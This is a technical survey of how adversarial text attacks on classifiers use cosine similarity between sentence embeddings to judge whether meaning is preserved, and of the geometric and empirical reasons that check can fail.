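# Cosine similarity between deep features as a test that adversarial examples keep their meaning

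## What the similarity constraint is for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model, called the target model, gets it wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. Researchers search for such inputs to measure how robust a model is, and some add them to the training data to try to make it more robust. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of the same name, gives an example. A sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When an attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier switched to negative with a confidence that rounds to 100%. Both sentences praise the actor, so the negative rating is an error.

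A person can see at a glance whether a changed input keeps its meaning, but an attack may try a great many changes to each input, so a program has to filter them. The program usually passes the original and changed inputs through an encoder, a deep network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its embedding. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between them and ranges from −1 to 1. Under the rule called the similarity constraint, the program discards the change if this score falls below a fixed threshold τ. For text, the most common encoder has been the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which maps a sentence of any length to 512 numbers. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) and *SSCAE* (2024) both use it for this constraint.

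Without a constraint on meaning, a successful attack would not show that the classifier had made a mistake. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attack on a sentiment classifier could replace "amazing" with "awful", and the classifier would be right to change its output.

### Why pixel distance has no counterpart in text

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where the attacker may change the picture as long as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Here x is the original, x′ is the changed version and ε is a small bound. The distance is often the largest change at any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the straight-line distance over all pixels (the ℓ2 norm). In the best-known example, adding faint noise to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it "gibbon", though people see no difference. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that such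 bounds are easy to compute and correlate with perceived difference, and that audio has a similar bound measured in decibels. The bound also keeps the correct label the same, because a picture that looks unchanged still shows a panda.

Text is made of discrete symbols, so a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning. In one of their examples, changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" alters the sense with only a few letters. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" is badly misspelled, but a reader can still recover the sense. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues warn in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial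 Examples* that replacing one word can drastically change a document's meaning.

Discreteness is only part of the problem. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers of DNA sequences, which are also discrete. Different three-letter groups of DNA can code for the same amino acid, so an attack can swap one group for another without changing the resulting protein. They set the distance between two sequences to zero if the sequences differ only by such swaps, and to infinity otherwise. Even under this strict rule, the accuracy of one recurrent network fell from 94.6% to 8.9%. The genetic code provides a table of exact equivalents, but no such table covers whole sentences in natural language, so the encoder's score serves as an estimate of equivalence.

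### The two-part test

Write F for the target model and S for the similarity function. A changed input x′ counts as a valid adversarial example for x when

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ τ.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the attack TextFooler, states the test in terms of S(x, x′), the cosine of the angle between E(x) and E(x′), where E is an encoder. As the *Reevaluating* paper makes explicit, the target must also have classified x correctly, because otherwise a changed output might be a correction.

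The formula doesn't include the correct answer for x′, so the similarity condition is the only basis for assuming that the answer hasn't changed. The condition can accept a change of meaning (a false pass) or reject a harmless change (a false rejection).

Morris gives an example of a change that the constraint would wrongly accept. It comes from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the target correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows from it. An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the target correctly predicts a contradiction. But the USE embeddings of the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.93, so a constraint with τ = 0.9 would accept the change, and the target's correct answer would be counted as an error. Morris calls such an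 input a second-order adversarial example because it fools the encoder used as the constraint, whatever the target predicts. As he points out, the constraint is itself a learned model, so when an attack reports success, one of the two models has made a mistake, but we can't tell which from the report alone.

The constraint's errors affect the attack success rate, the number most papers report first. This rate is the share of inputs for which the search finds an accepted change that makes the target err. False passes raise it and false rejections lower it, so the same target can look fragile under a lenient constraint and robust under a strict one.

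### The search loop

In the *TextAttack* paper, Morris and colleagues break an attack down into four parts: a transformation that proposes changes, a set of constraints, a goal function that checks the target's output, and a search method that decides what to try next. Put together, they form a loop:

1. Propose a change, for instance a synonym for one word.
2. Compute the similarity between the result and the original, and refuse the change if the score is below τ.
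3. Query the target with what remains.
4. Stop if the output has changed in the desired way. Otherwise keep the most promising version and go back to the start.

Attacks apply the similarity constraint differently. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) built TextBugger to attack commercial text-analysis services and models they had trained themselves. It ranks the words of a document by their influence on the classifier, then alters them one at a time. For each word it tries several alterations, including misspellings and words with similar meanings, and chooses the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It checks the similarity only after making this choice. If the score has dropped to the threshold, TextBugger abandons the document, whereas TextFooler rejects only the candidate that fails and continues with the others.

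The attack loop searches for changes that alter the target model's output, and if the target model is accurate, changing a sentence's meaning is one of the surest ways to do that. Candidates that reverse the meaning are therefore more likely to end the search than candidates that preserve it, if they pass the encoder's similarity check. As a result, an encoder that makes few mistakes on randomly chosen sentence pairs can make many more on the pairs that an attack returns.

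### Meaning, label and appearance

Papers on this subject use "semantic" loosely. The word can indicate that x′ has the same meaning as x, the same correct label, or much the same appearance. The distinction seldom matters for images. Xu and colleagues note that a visually similar picture generally keeps its label, whereas a sentence can reverse its sentiment with little change in wording.

An attack can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. In the *Reevaluating* paper, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, and an attack that replaces "why" with "wherefore". The two words are synonyms, so the change would pass even a perfect test of meaning. But "wherefore" belongs to the older language, so the correct label may now be Early Modern, and the classifier would then be right to change its output. The same problem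 arises wherever the label depends on style, period or authorship, and a better encoder of meaning does not solve it.

Attacks also commonly change what a text says without changing its correct label. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), an early paper by Volodymyr Kuleshov and three colleagues, includes a restaurant review in which the attack changed "wednesday" to "friday". This alters a detail about the customer's habits, but the review is still favourable. It is therefore a usable adversarial example for testing sentiment classification, though a strict reading of "same meaning" would exclude it.

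Evidence that an altered text keeps its label does not establish that it keeps its meaning. Kuleshov's group asked people to label 100 test items in original and altered form, with five judgements for each. Accuracy went from 93% on the originals to 87% on the altered versions for restaurant reviews, from 64% to 58% for fake news, and from 87% to 93% for spam. The group concluded that the alterations preserved the key semantics well enough for people to recognise them, but the figures show only that the labels mostly survived. The paper's error analysis lists changes of meaning, such as a claim of responsibility for a "shooting" that became one for a "filming".

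Appearance is separate from both meaning and label. TextBugger changes "foolish" to "fo0lish", which looks almost the same and which readers still recognize, so meaning, label and appearance are all preserved. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning but may share almost no words with the original. Several authors treat grammar and naturalness as separate requirements. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, require an unchanged human label, the same meaning and fluent language, much as Jin's group did earlier.

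A robustness test depends on the correct label staying the same, because an adversarial example is by definition an input whose correct output has not changed. The cosine score is only indirect evidence of this, since it estimates how close two inputs are in meaning, and inputs close in meaning usually, but not always, share a label. Xu and colleagues go further and hold that only people can judge whether the label has stayed the same.

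### Constraint, penalty and reported figure

Attacks can use the same similarity score in different ways, and readers need to know which way to interpret the results. When the score is a hard constraint, the attack rejects any candidate that scores below a threshold τ. TextBugger does this with a threshold of 0.8.

As a penalty, the score enters the quantity that the attack tries to maximise, for example J(x′) + λ·S(x, x′), where J measures how far the target has gone wrong and λ sets the price of lost similarity. Xu and colleagues describe a family of attacks with this general shape, which maximise the target's loss while they minimise the difference between original and altered input. A penalty gives the search a reason to prefer closer candidates, but it guarantees no minimum, since a large enough gain in J can pay for any loss in S. (Some image attacks reverse the sign and lower feature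 similarity on purpose.)

Finally, authors can report the score after the attack is over. Xu's group did this with USE for six attacks, most of which had no USE constraint in the search. Jin and colleagues used the score both to reject candidates during the attack and to report results. Their average scores on text classification range from 0.57, for attacks on the language model BERT with short news items, to 0.89, for attacks on a convolutional network with long film reviews. An average doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. It also depends on the length of the text and the share of words the attack changed. The news items averaged 43 words, of which the attack changed 22%, while the film reviews averaged 215 words, of which it changed 3.5%.

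High similarity scores are weak evidence that texts kept their meaning when the same encoder was used to filter them. Li and colleagues found that almost 90% of their altered film reviews kept a similarity of at least 0.9, and took this as a sign that the texts were still useful to human readers. But their search had already excluded everything at or below 0.8, so the high scores were partly a product of the procedure, and any blind spot in USE would affect both the filter and the reported scores. Their user study, in which people correctly recognised 94.9% of the adversarial texts, is better evidence because it does not rely on the encoder.

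### From thought vectors to the Universal Sentence Encoder

The 2018 paper by Kuleshov's group already contained most of the idea. It proposed a general constraint function for altered inputs, with pixel distance as the special case for images. For text, it compared "thought vectors", which can come from any mapping that places sentences of similar meaning close together. In practice, the group averaged the vectors of the individual words and required the Euclidean distance between the original and altered text to be below 0.2. An average ignores word order, so a scrambled sentence gets the same vector as the original. The group therefore added a language model and required it to assign both versions a similar probability.

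This paper measures similarity by the Euclidean distance between thought vectors, although the overview table in the *TextAttack* paper lists the measure as cosine similarity. The library's code, shown in the TextAttack documentation, sets a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.2, in agreement with the original, so the code is the better guide for reproducing the attack. The thought vectors are different from those in *Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015), which come from a network trained to reconstruct the sentences around a given passage.

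The combination that became standard, USE embeddings with a lower bound on their cosine, appears in TextBugger at the end of 2018 and in TextFooler the following year. Four of the 16 attacks that the *TextAttack* paper catalogued in 2020 used it: TextBugger, TextFooler, and the newer BAE and BERT-Attack, which take their replacement words from a language model. The skip-thought idea became part of this combination through USE rather than through Kuleshov. According to Herel and colleagues, USE's training includes a task similar to skip-thought, in which a network learns about a sentence from its neighbours.

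## What cosine similarity measures and what it assumes about the embedding

Write u for the embedding of the original input and v for the embedding of the changed one. Their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of u. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying either embedding by a positive number does not change the score. If either embedding is all zeros, the score is undefined.

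### Angle, distance and angular similarity

Dividing each embedding by its own length gives two vectors of length 1, û and v̂, and the cosine is their dot product. Expanding the square gives the distance between them:

‖û − v̂‖² = ‖û‖² + ‖v̂‖² − 2 û · v̂ = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

Bouhsine (2026) points out in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that cosine and Euclidean distance rank pairs of unit vectors in the same order. Some authors use angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians. The table converts four cosine scores to the other scales.

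| Cosine similarity | Angle | Distance between unit vectors | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.20 | 0.936 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.45 | 0.856 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.63 | 0.795 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.667 |

The same changes pass under cosine and angular similarity, as long as the threshold is converted between the two scales. Confusing the scales does little harm near 0.8, where they almost agree, but it matters more elsewhere. An angular similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of 0.95, and an angular similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0, which means the embeddings are at right angles.

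Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of small differences, because it barely changes when the angle between the vectors is near zero. For a small angle θ, 1 − cos θ is roughly θ²/2, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the score's drop from 1. Two unit vectors with a score of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, a fifth of their length.

### The cone of accepted embeddings

For an original embedding u, the similarity constraint accepts every embedding v with û · v ≥ τ‖v‖. These embeddings form a cone with its tip at the origin, its axis along u, and an angle of arccos τ between its axis and its side. The cone extends indefinitely because cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length.

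When τ is positive the cone is convex, which means that the straight line between any two accepted embeddings contains only accepted embeddings. To see this, take accepted embeddings v and w and a point λv + (1 − λ)w between them, with λ from 0 to 1. Then

û · (λv + (1 − λ)w) ≥ τ(λ‖v‖ + (1 − λ)‖w‖) ≥ τ‖λv + (1 − λ)w‖.

The first step adds the two conditions, and the second uses the triangle inequality, which gives the bound in the needed direction only if τ isn't negative. If τ is negative, the accepted region is more than half of the space and consists of everything outside a cone that points away from u. A line segment between two accepted embeddings can then cross that cone.

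In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) train a spam filter against a simulated spammer who moves embeddings directly, subject to a cosine constraint. They state a different result in their second proposition: the accepted set is non-convex for every threshold between −1 and 1 when all coordinates of the original embedding are equal. Their proof takes an embedding on the boundary whose dot product with the original is negative, then shuffles its coordinates to get a second boundary point. The midpoint of the two has the same dot product with the original but is shorter, so its cosine is more negative and it lies outside the set.

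A point on the boundary can have a negative dot product only if the threshold is negative, so the proof doesn't cover positive thresholds. When the dot product is positive, the midpoint's shorter length raises its cosine and puts it further inside the cone. The paper's illustration uses a negative threshold, but its experiments use 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, for which the accepted set is convex.

This convexity holds for embeddings but not necessarily for the inputs that produce them. For example, an encoder might map a number x to the pair (cos x, sin x). If the original is x = 0 and τ is 0.8, the constraint accepts every number within 0.64 of a multiple of 2π, because the encoder's output repeats every 2π. The accepted inputs form separate intervals, some of them far from the original. When accepted inputs are separated like this, a search that moves in small steps and rejects any step with similarity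 below τ may never reach some of them. Real encoders are much more complicated, and two sentences don't even have a midpoint at which to test convexity.

### Five assumptions

Treating "the score is at least τ" as "the meaning is the same" relies on five assumptions about the encoder:

1. A harmless change keeps the direction of the embedding nearly the same.
2. A change of meaning turns the embedding by more than the threshold allows.
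3. The length of the embedding carries no meaning.
4. A given score stands for the same closeness of meaning whatever the input.
5. All of this holds for inputs that a search has selected, as well as for ordinary ones.

### Does the direction follow the meaning?

An example from Benfield and colleagues appears to support comparing embeddings by direction. They reworded the spam email "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." With 128-dimensional embeddings from BERT, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.992. A string of random letters still scored 0.735 against the original, an angle of about 43°.

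Their suggested threshold of 0.9 separates these two cases, but 0.7 would accept the random letters. They don't report how high two unrelated emails score with this encoder, so any pair of texts may score close to 0.735. Gibberish is also easier for the constraint to reject than a fluent sentence with one or two changed facts. Morris's altered sentence about the seated men, for example, still scored 0.93.

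One reason for such high scores is that the cosine is a sum over all coordinates, so agreement on most of them can outweigh disagreement on a few. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) show this for single words in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*. They centre the embeddings, put them on a common scale and rotate them so that many axes correspond to a recognisable topic. The cosine of "ultraviolet" and "light" is then 0.485, of which 0.296 comes from one axis they label "spectrum". The rotation itself does not change the cosine, so the breakdown only shows where the score comes from.

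The same sum shows that if a unit vector has the value a on some axis, reversing the sign of that value lowers its cosine with the original vector from 1 to 1 − 2a². In Yamagiwa and colleagues' example, "ultraviolet" has a value of 0.142 on the biology axis, so a complete reversal there would still leave a cosine of 0.96. A threshold of 0.9 allows the complete reversal of any set of axes that together make up to 5% of the squared length. If an encoder represents the difference between a word and its antonym in such a small part of the embedding, swapping one for the other will still satisfy the constraint.

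Benchmarks with human labels show the same weakness on a larger scale. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 encoders on seven datasets, using the rank correlation between similarity scores and human labels (1 would be perfect agreement). The ten encoders with the most evenly spread embeddings averaged 0.857 on the STS Benchmark, which contains ordinary sentence pairs with graded similarity ratings, but only 0.236 on PAWS. PAWS pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning because the word order differs. Its yes-or-no labels keep the correlation below 1 even for a perfect encoder, but the same encoders averaged 0.593 on a dataset of duplicate Quora questions that also has yes-or-no labels. Attacks usually leave most of the words in place, so the pairs they produce resemble PAWS in that respect.

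### Does the length carry any meaning?

*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) says that using cosine implicitly assumes an embedding's length contains nothing relevant to the task. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite earlier work that gives this assumption some support for single words, in which the length of a word's embedding reflects the word's importance and the direction reflects its meaning. Parupudi's comparison also supports it for sentences. The plain dot product, which keeps the lengths, had a rank correlation with human labels 0.082 lower than cosine on average.

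An embedding's length can still be informative. According to *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), it reflects the confidence of networks that learn without labels, and earlier work found shorter embeddings for inputs unlike the training data. Checking length might therefore help flag gibberish whose embedding points in the right direction. This can't work for encoders that scale their output to length 1, as several popular sentence encoders do.

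### Rescaling the coordinates

Two vectors in the plane are enough to show how much the cosine depends on the relative scale of the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Now shrink the second coordinate tenfold in both. The vectors become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine is

(1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98.

If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold instead, the cosine becomes −0.98. Neither change loses information, since multiplying or dividing by ten restores the original vectors. But the pair would satisfy a constraint with τ = 0.9 in one case and fail it in the others.

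Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that training can leave the scale of each embedding coordinate undetermined. They study linear models used in recommender systems, where the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding predicts the user's interest in the item. Suppose the user's embedding is (a, b) and the item's is (1, 1), so the prediction is a + b. If the second coordinate shrinks tenfold for all items and grows tenfold for all users, the embeddings become (a, 10b) and (1, 0.1). The prediction is still a + b, but the cosines between items have changed.

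In general, if the matrices A and B are a solution, then AD and BD⁻¹ give the same predictions for any invertible diagonal matrix D, because the two factors cancel in the product ABᵀ. Whether training prefers one D over another depends on the regularisation, the penalty on large values that helps to prevent overfitting. Steck and colleagues analyse two common penalties:

- A penalty on the product, λ‖ABᵀ‖², is the same for every D. All the rescaled solutions are equally good, so the cosines are arbitrary. When the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of D even gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.
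- Separate penalties on the user embeddings and the item embeddings determine the scale, apart from rotations that don't affect the cosine. The cosines are then unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of meaning.

In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three moderate choices of D under the first penalty gave very different cosines between items for the same trained model.

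The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different regularisation, but they don't prove this. Part of the argument still applies to many image classifiers, because they end in a linear layer that multiplies each feature by a weight. Shrinking a feature and enlarging its weights to match changes the cosines between feature vectors but not the classifier's output. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine these cosines, although a penalty on the weights may.

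Bouhsine replies that the training objective causes the problem. He argues that if training itself keeps the embeddings at length 1, they can't be rescaled arbitrarily, because that would change their lengths. Sentence-transformers, a widely used family of text encoders, and CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space, both use cosine during training. Bouhsine concedes that scaling embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't remove the problem, and that deep networks may contain hidden rescalings in their layers.

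His proof that unit length rules out every rescaling has a gap. Scaled to length 1, the vectors from the example above are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. He overlooks that a gain in one coordinate can cancel a loss in another. His practical advice to prefer encoders trained with cosine still holds, because the cancellation would have to work for every embedding at once, which is unlikely with thousands of varied inputs.

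An attack normally uses a fixed encoder, so the score of a given pair is at least reproducible. Steck and colleagues question whether the scale that training happened to produce matches differences in meaning, and only a comparison with human judgements can answer that.

### A component that all embeddings share

A large component shared by all embeddings also distorts cosine similarity. Suppose a and b are unit vectors at right angles, and we add to both the same vector of length 3, which is at right angles to each of them. The dot product of the sums is 0 + 9 = 9 and each sum has length √10, so the cosine rises from 0 to 9/10, enough to meet a threshold of 0.9.

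If two embeddings have a cosine of r after the shared component is removed, the full embeddings have a cosine of (r + 9)/10. As r goes from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the full cosine goes only from 0.8 to 1. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept every pair, and requiring r ≥ 0.8 would take a threshold of 0.98.

The shared component does not change the order of the pairs, because (r + 9)/10 increases with r. An encoder with a large shared component can therefore do well on benchmarks that test only the ranking of pairs, even if a threshold chosen for another encoder is meaningless when applied to it. Rescaling the coordinates, however, can change the order.

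Two simple measurements detect such a component, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses both on embeddings of computer code. The first is the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs, and the second is the length of the average embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings. In the example above, if there were many embeddings and their unshared parts cancelled out, the first would be 0.9 and the second 3/√10, or about 0.95. Values near 0 would mean that the embeddings have no common direction.

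### How unevenly current encoders spread their embeddings

Anisotropy means that embeddings crowd into a small part of the space. The term covers both a shared direction and a few coordinates that vary much more than the rest. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore reports both the average cosine and IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread across dimensions. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes the average cosine but not IsoScore.

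Parupudi's measurements of 19 encoders make the difference clear. The table shows seven of them.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the most variable coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

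The first four are language models without further training for similarity, and the last three are encoders trained to compare texts. Two random sentences score 0.996 with GPT-2, so none of the usual thresholds would reject anything. Random pairs average 0.696 with E5-large, but its variance is evenly spread, and Parupudi found that cosine ranks pairs about as well as any simple alternative for encoders of this kind.

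In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), Tacheny showed that the same cosine threshold can give very different results with different encoders. He compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark. All six ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.813 and 0.864. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base and 84.5% with GTE-base, while people rated 24.5% of them at 0.8 or higher. Most of the difference was in scale. The six encoders became much more consistent when Tacheny fitted an increasing function to human ratings for each one, which leaves the order of pairs essentially unchanged.

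Average cosine also depends on the type of text. For descriptions of invoices, *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports an average between 0.28 and 0.50 for the sentence encoder SBERT, depending on the input format, and between 0.93 and 0.97 for the language model DeBERTa. Texts from one field share topic and style, which may raise the scores of even a well-spread encoder. Neither Parupudi nor Tacheny tested USE. Anyone using USE or another encoder can embed a few thousand random pairs from the data under test and compare their average cosine with τ. If the two are close, the constraint rejects very little.

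### Whether centring or whitening helps

Centring subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, which removes the shared component in the example above. Some methods also remove the directions in which the embeddings vary most. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.833 between arbitrary pairs of papers on transport research. Subtracting the average, removing the leading direction and putting all coordinates on the same scale lowered the median to −0.010.

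Whether removing the leading directions improves the ranking of pairs depends on the encoder. Parupudi removed the ten leading directions from each of his encoders. For the nine whose variance was concentrated in few directions, the average rank correlation with human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions from these nine had little effect, so the improvement came from removing the leading directions specifically. For the ten encoders whose variance was well spread, the average correlation fell by 0.014, because their leading directions contained useful information.

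Removing the shared component brings only small gains for current encoders trained to compare texts. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested five models on a large benchmark of embedding tasks. Removing the leading or average direction and rescaling to length 1 raised the scores of Snowflake-m and E5-large by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, and those of BGE by 0.2 to 0.3. Centring without rescaling changed the scores by between −0.15 and +0.07 points. Results on such benchmarks depend mostly on the order of the similarities, which a shared component hardly changes, so these figures probably understate how much centring affects the cosine similarities that a fixed threshold has to separate.

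Whitening goes further and rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance, which would undo the tenfold shrinking of the second coordinate in the earlier example. It also amplifies low-variance directions that contain mostly noise. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that the best degree of evenness may depend on the task, with similarity and retrieval tending to benefit from an even spread and classification and clustering from a less even one. A similarity constraint is most like the similarity and retrieval tasks, but the results for well-spread encoders are a reason to measure before correcting anything. Any such correction changes the similarity scale, so thresholds from earlier papers no longer apply.

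### Common words and rare words

Even after centring, the same score may mean different things for different inputs to one encoder. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words. They used pairs of sentences that share a word, and experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both. For each pair, they computed the cosine between BERT's two embeddings of the word and predicted "same meaning" above a threshold of 0.8, tuned on training data. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% as having the same meaning, but the cosine reached the threshold in only 25%.

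Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, which could explain their lower scores. But the effect of frequency remained when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of meanings, part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. It also remained in a second dataset, where people rated the similarity of words from 1 to 10. Adding frequency to a linear model of these ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%, so a simple correction for frequency doesn't solve the problem.

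They propose a geometric explanation. BERT gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, and a frequent word's embeddings are spread over a larger region. Across 39,621 words, the logarithm of a word's frequency had a correlation of 0.62 with the radius of the smallest ball containing ten of its embeddings. They show in two dimensions that a larger ball covers a wider range of angles, so a smaller share of its points falls within a fixed angle of another word. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why a frequent word has a low similarity to itself in other sentences.

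These results concern single words and one encoder. If the effect extends to whole sentences, a fixed threshold would reject more harmless changes to common words and accept more changes involving rare words, which would favour attacks that insert unusual synonyms.

### Inputs that a search has selected

The measurements above all use sentence pairs that no attack had selected, whereas an attack tends to return pairs that the constraint wrongly accepts. Suppose an attack proposes 1,000 changes, of which 900 are harmless and 100 alter the correct label. The constraint accepts all the harmless changes and only 5 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the accepted changes are false passes. If the target model errs on 1% of the harmless changes and correctly changes its output for 4 of the 5 false passes, the attack reports 13 successes, and 4 of them (31%) are changes to which the target responded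 correctly.

These numbers are invented, but the spam example of Benfield and colleagues shows the same pressure. They scored each email by how badly it failed to evade the spam filter, so a lower score is better for the spammer. The sensible rewording scored 0.869 and the random letters scored 0.443. A search guided only by this score would choose the random letters, and whether the constraint prevents this depends only on where the threshold lies relative to 0.735.

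## Choosing and testing a text encoder

A word-substitution attack leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so the encoder used for the similarity constraint has to distinguish word swaps that keep the meaning from swaps that change it. Encoders differ widely in this ability, largely because of their training, and general benchmarks hardly measure it.

### Five ways to compare two texts

The simplest option works on single words. Counter-fitting uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to adjust existing word vectors, moving synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. TextFooler uses such vectors to find replacement words. The cosine between two of these vectors compares a word with its replacement, but it is computed without the rest of the sentence. It therefore can't detect a synonym with the wrong sense for its context, two swapped names or an inserted "not".

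USE compares whole texts. Herel and colleagues report that, besides the task similar to skip-thought, its training included a task that pairs conversational messages with replies and a supervised task on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One of USE's two versions averages the embeddings of words and word pairs before any further processing, which discards most of the word order.

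Sentence-BERT fine-tunes BERT on pairs of sentences so that the cosine of their embeddings reflects how similar the sentences are, and many current encoders use a similar method with more data. The differences such an encoder can miss depend on the dissimilar pairs in its training data. If these are mostly sentences on unrelated topics, the encoder can tell them apart by topic alone and may never learn to separate a sentence from its negation.

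BERTScore compares two texts token by token, rather than reducing each to one vector. It embeds each token (a word or part of a word) in its context, finds the token in the other text with the highest cosine similarity, and averages the cosines of these best matches. The average can hide a single harmful change. If 19 of 20 tokens match perfectly and the last match has a cosine of 0.5, the score is still 0.975.

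The fifth option is the Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE), which Herel and colleagues designed for adversarial attacks. They took its embeddings from classifiers trained on labelled texts, hoping to avoid the trouble other encoders have with antonyms.

### Why shared context brings antonyms together

Many language models learn by predicting a word from the words around it. "Hot" and "cold" both fit "The soup is too ___", so training gives them similar vectors even though they are opposites. Herel and colleagues argue that this affects both BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, and USE, through its skip-thought task. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the same explanation for the high cosine between "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

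The effect is easy to see in word vectors. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) compared new vectors from GloVe, a method based on which words occur together, with human ratings of similarity. For one set of vectors, the ten largest disagreements were all antonyms, such as "agree" and "argue", whose vectors were too similar. For another set, six of the ten were antonyms.

These results contradict an assumption in *Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Herel, 2022), the master's thesis that first described SPE. The attack in the thesis replaces a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in GloVe, on the grounds that GloVe filters out antonyms. If GloVe doesn't, the attack will propose antonyms as well as synonyms, and only the similarity constraint can reject the antonyms.

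Labelled data can counteract the effect of shared context, but a small amount may not be enough. USE's training included SNLI's contradictions, and Herel and colleagues still found a cosine of 0.90 between "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad". Replacing "good" with "tasty" gave 0.89.

### How SPE works

SPE passes a text s through N classifiers, takes a vector C_k(s) from inside each one, and averages the vectors:

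e(s) = (1/N) · (C₁(s) + … + C_N(s)).

It then computes the cosine of e(s) and e(s′) and accepts the change if the result exceeds 0.95. Herel and colleagues use seven classifiers built with fastText, a library for training small and fast text classifiers. The thesis gives each vector ten coordinates, compared with 512 for USE. Their seven training datasets cover six tasks:

- entailment, in two datasets (SNLI and RTE)
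- whether a sentence is grammatical
- sentiment in film reviews (SST-2)
- sentiment in Yelp reviews of businesses
- emotion in tweets
- the quality of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow

Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers and tested many combinations of them on 400 sentence pairs from the *Reevaluating* paper, for which people had judged whether the meaning was preserved. Adding more classifiers to the best seven made the results worse. One of the classifiers that worsened the results had been trained to tell formal English from slang. Synonyms and antonyms can be equally formal, so its vectors didn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

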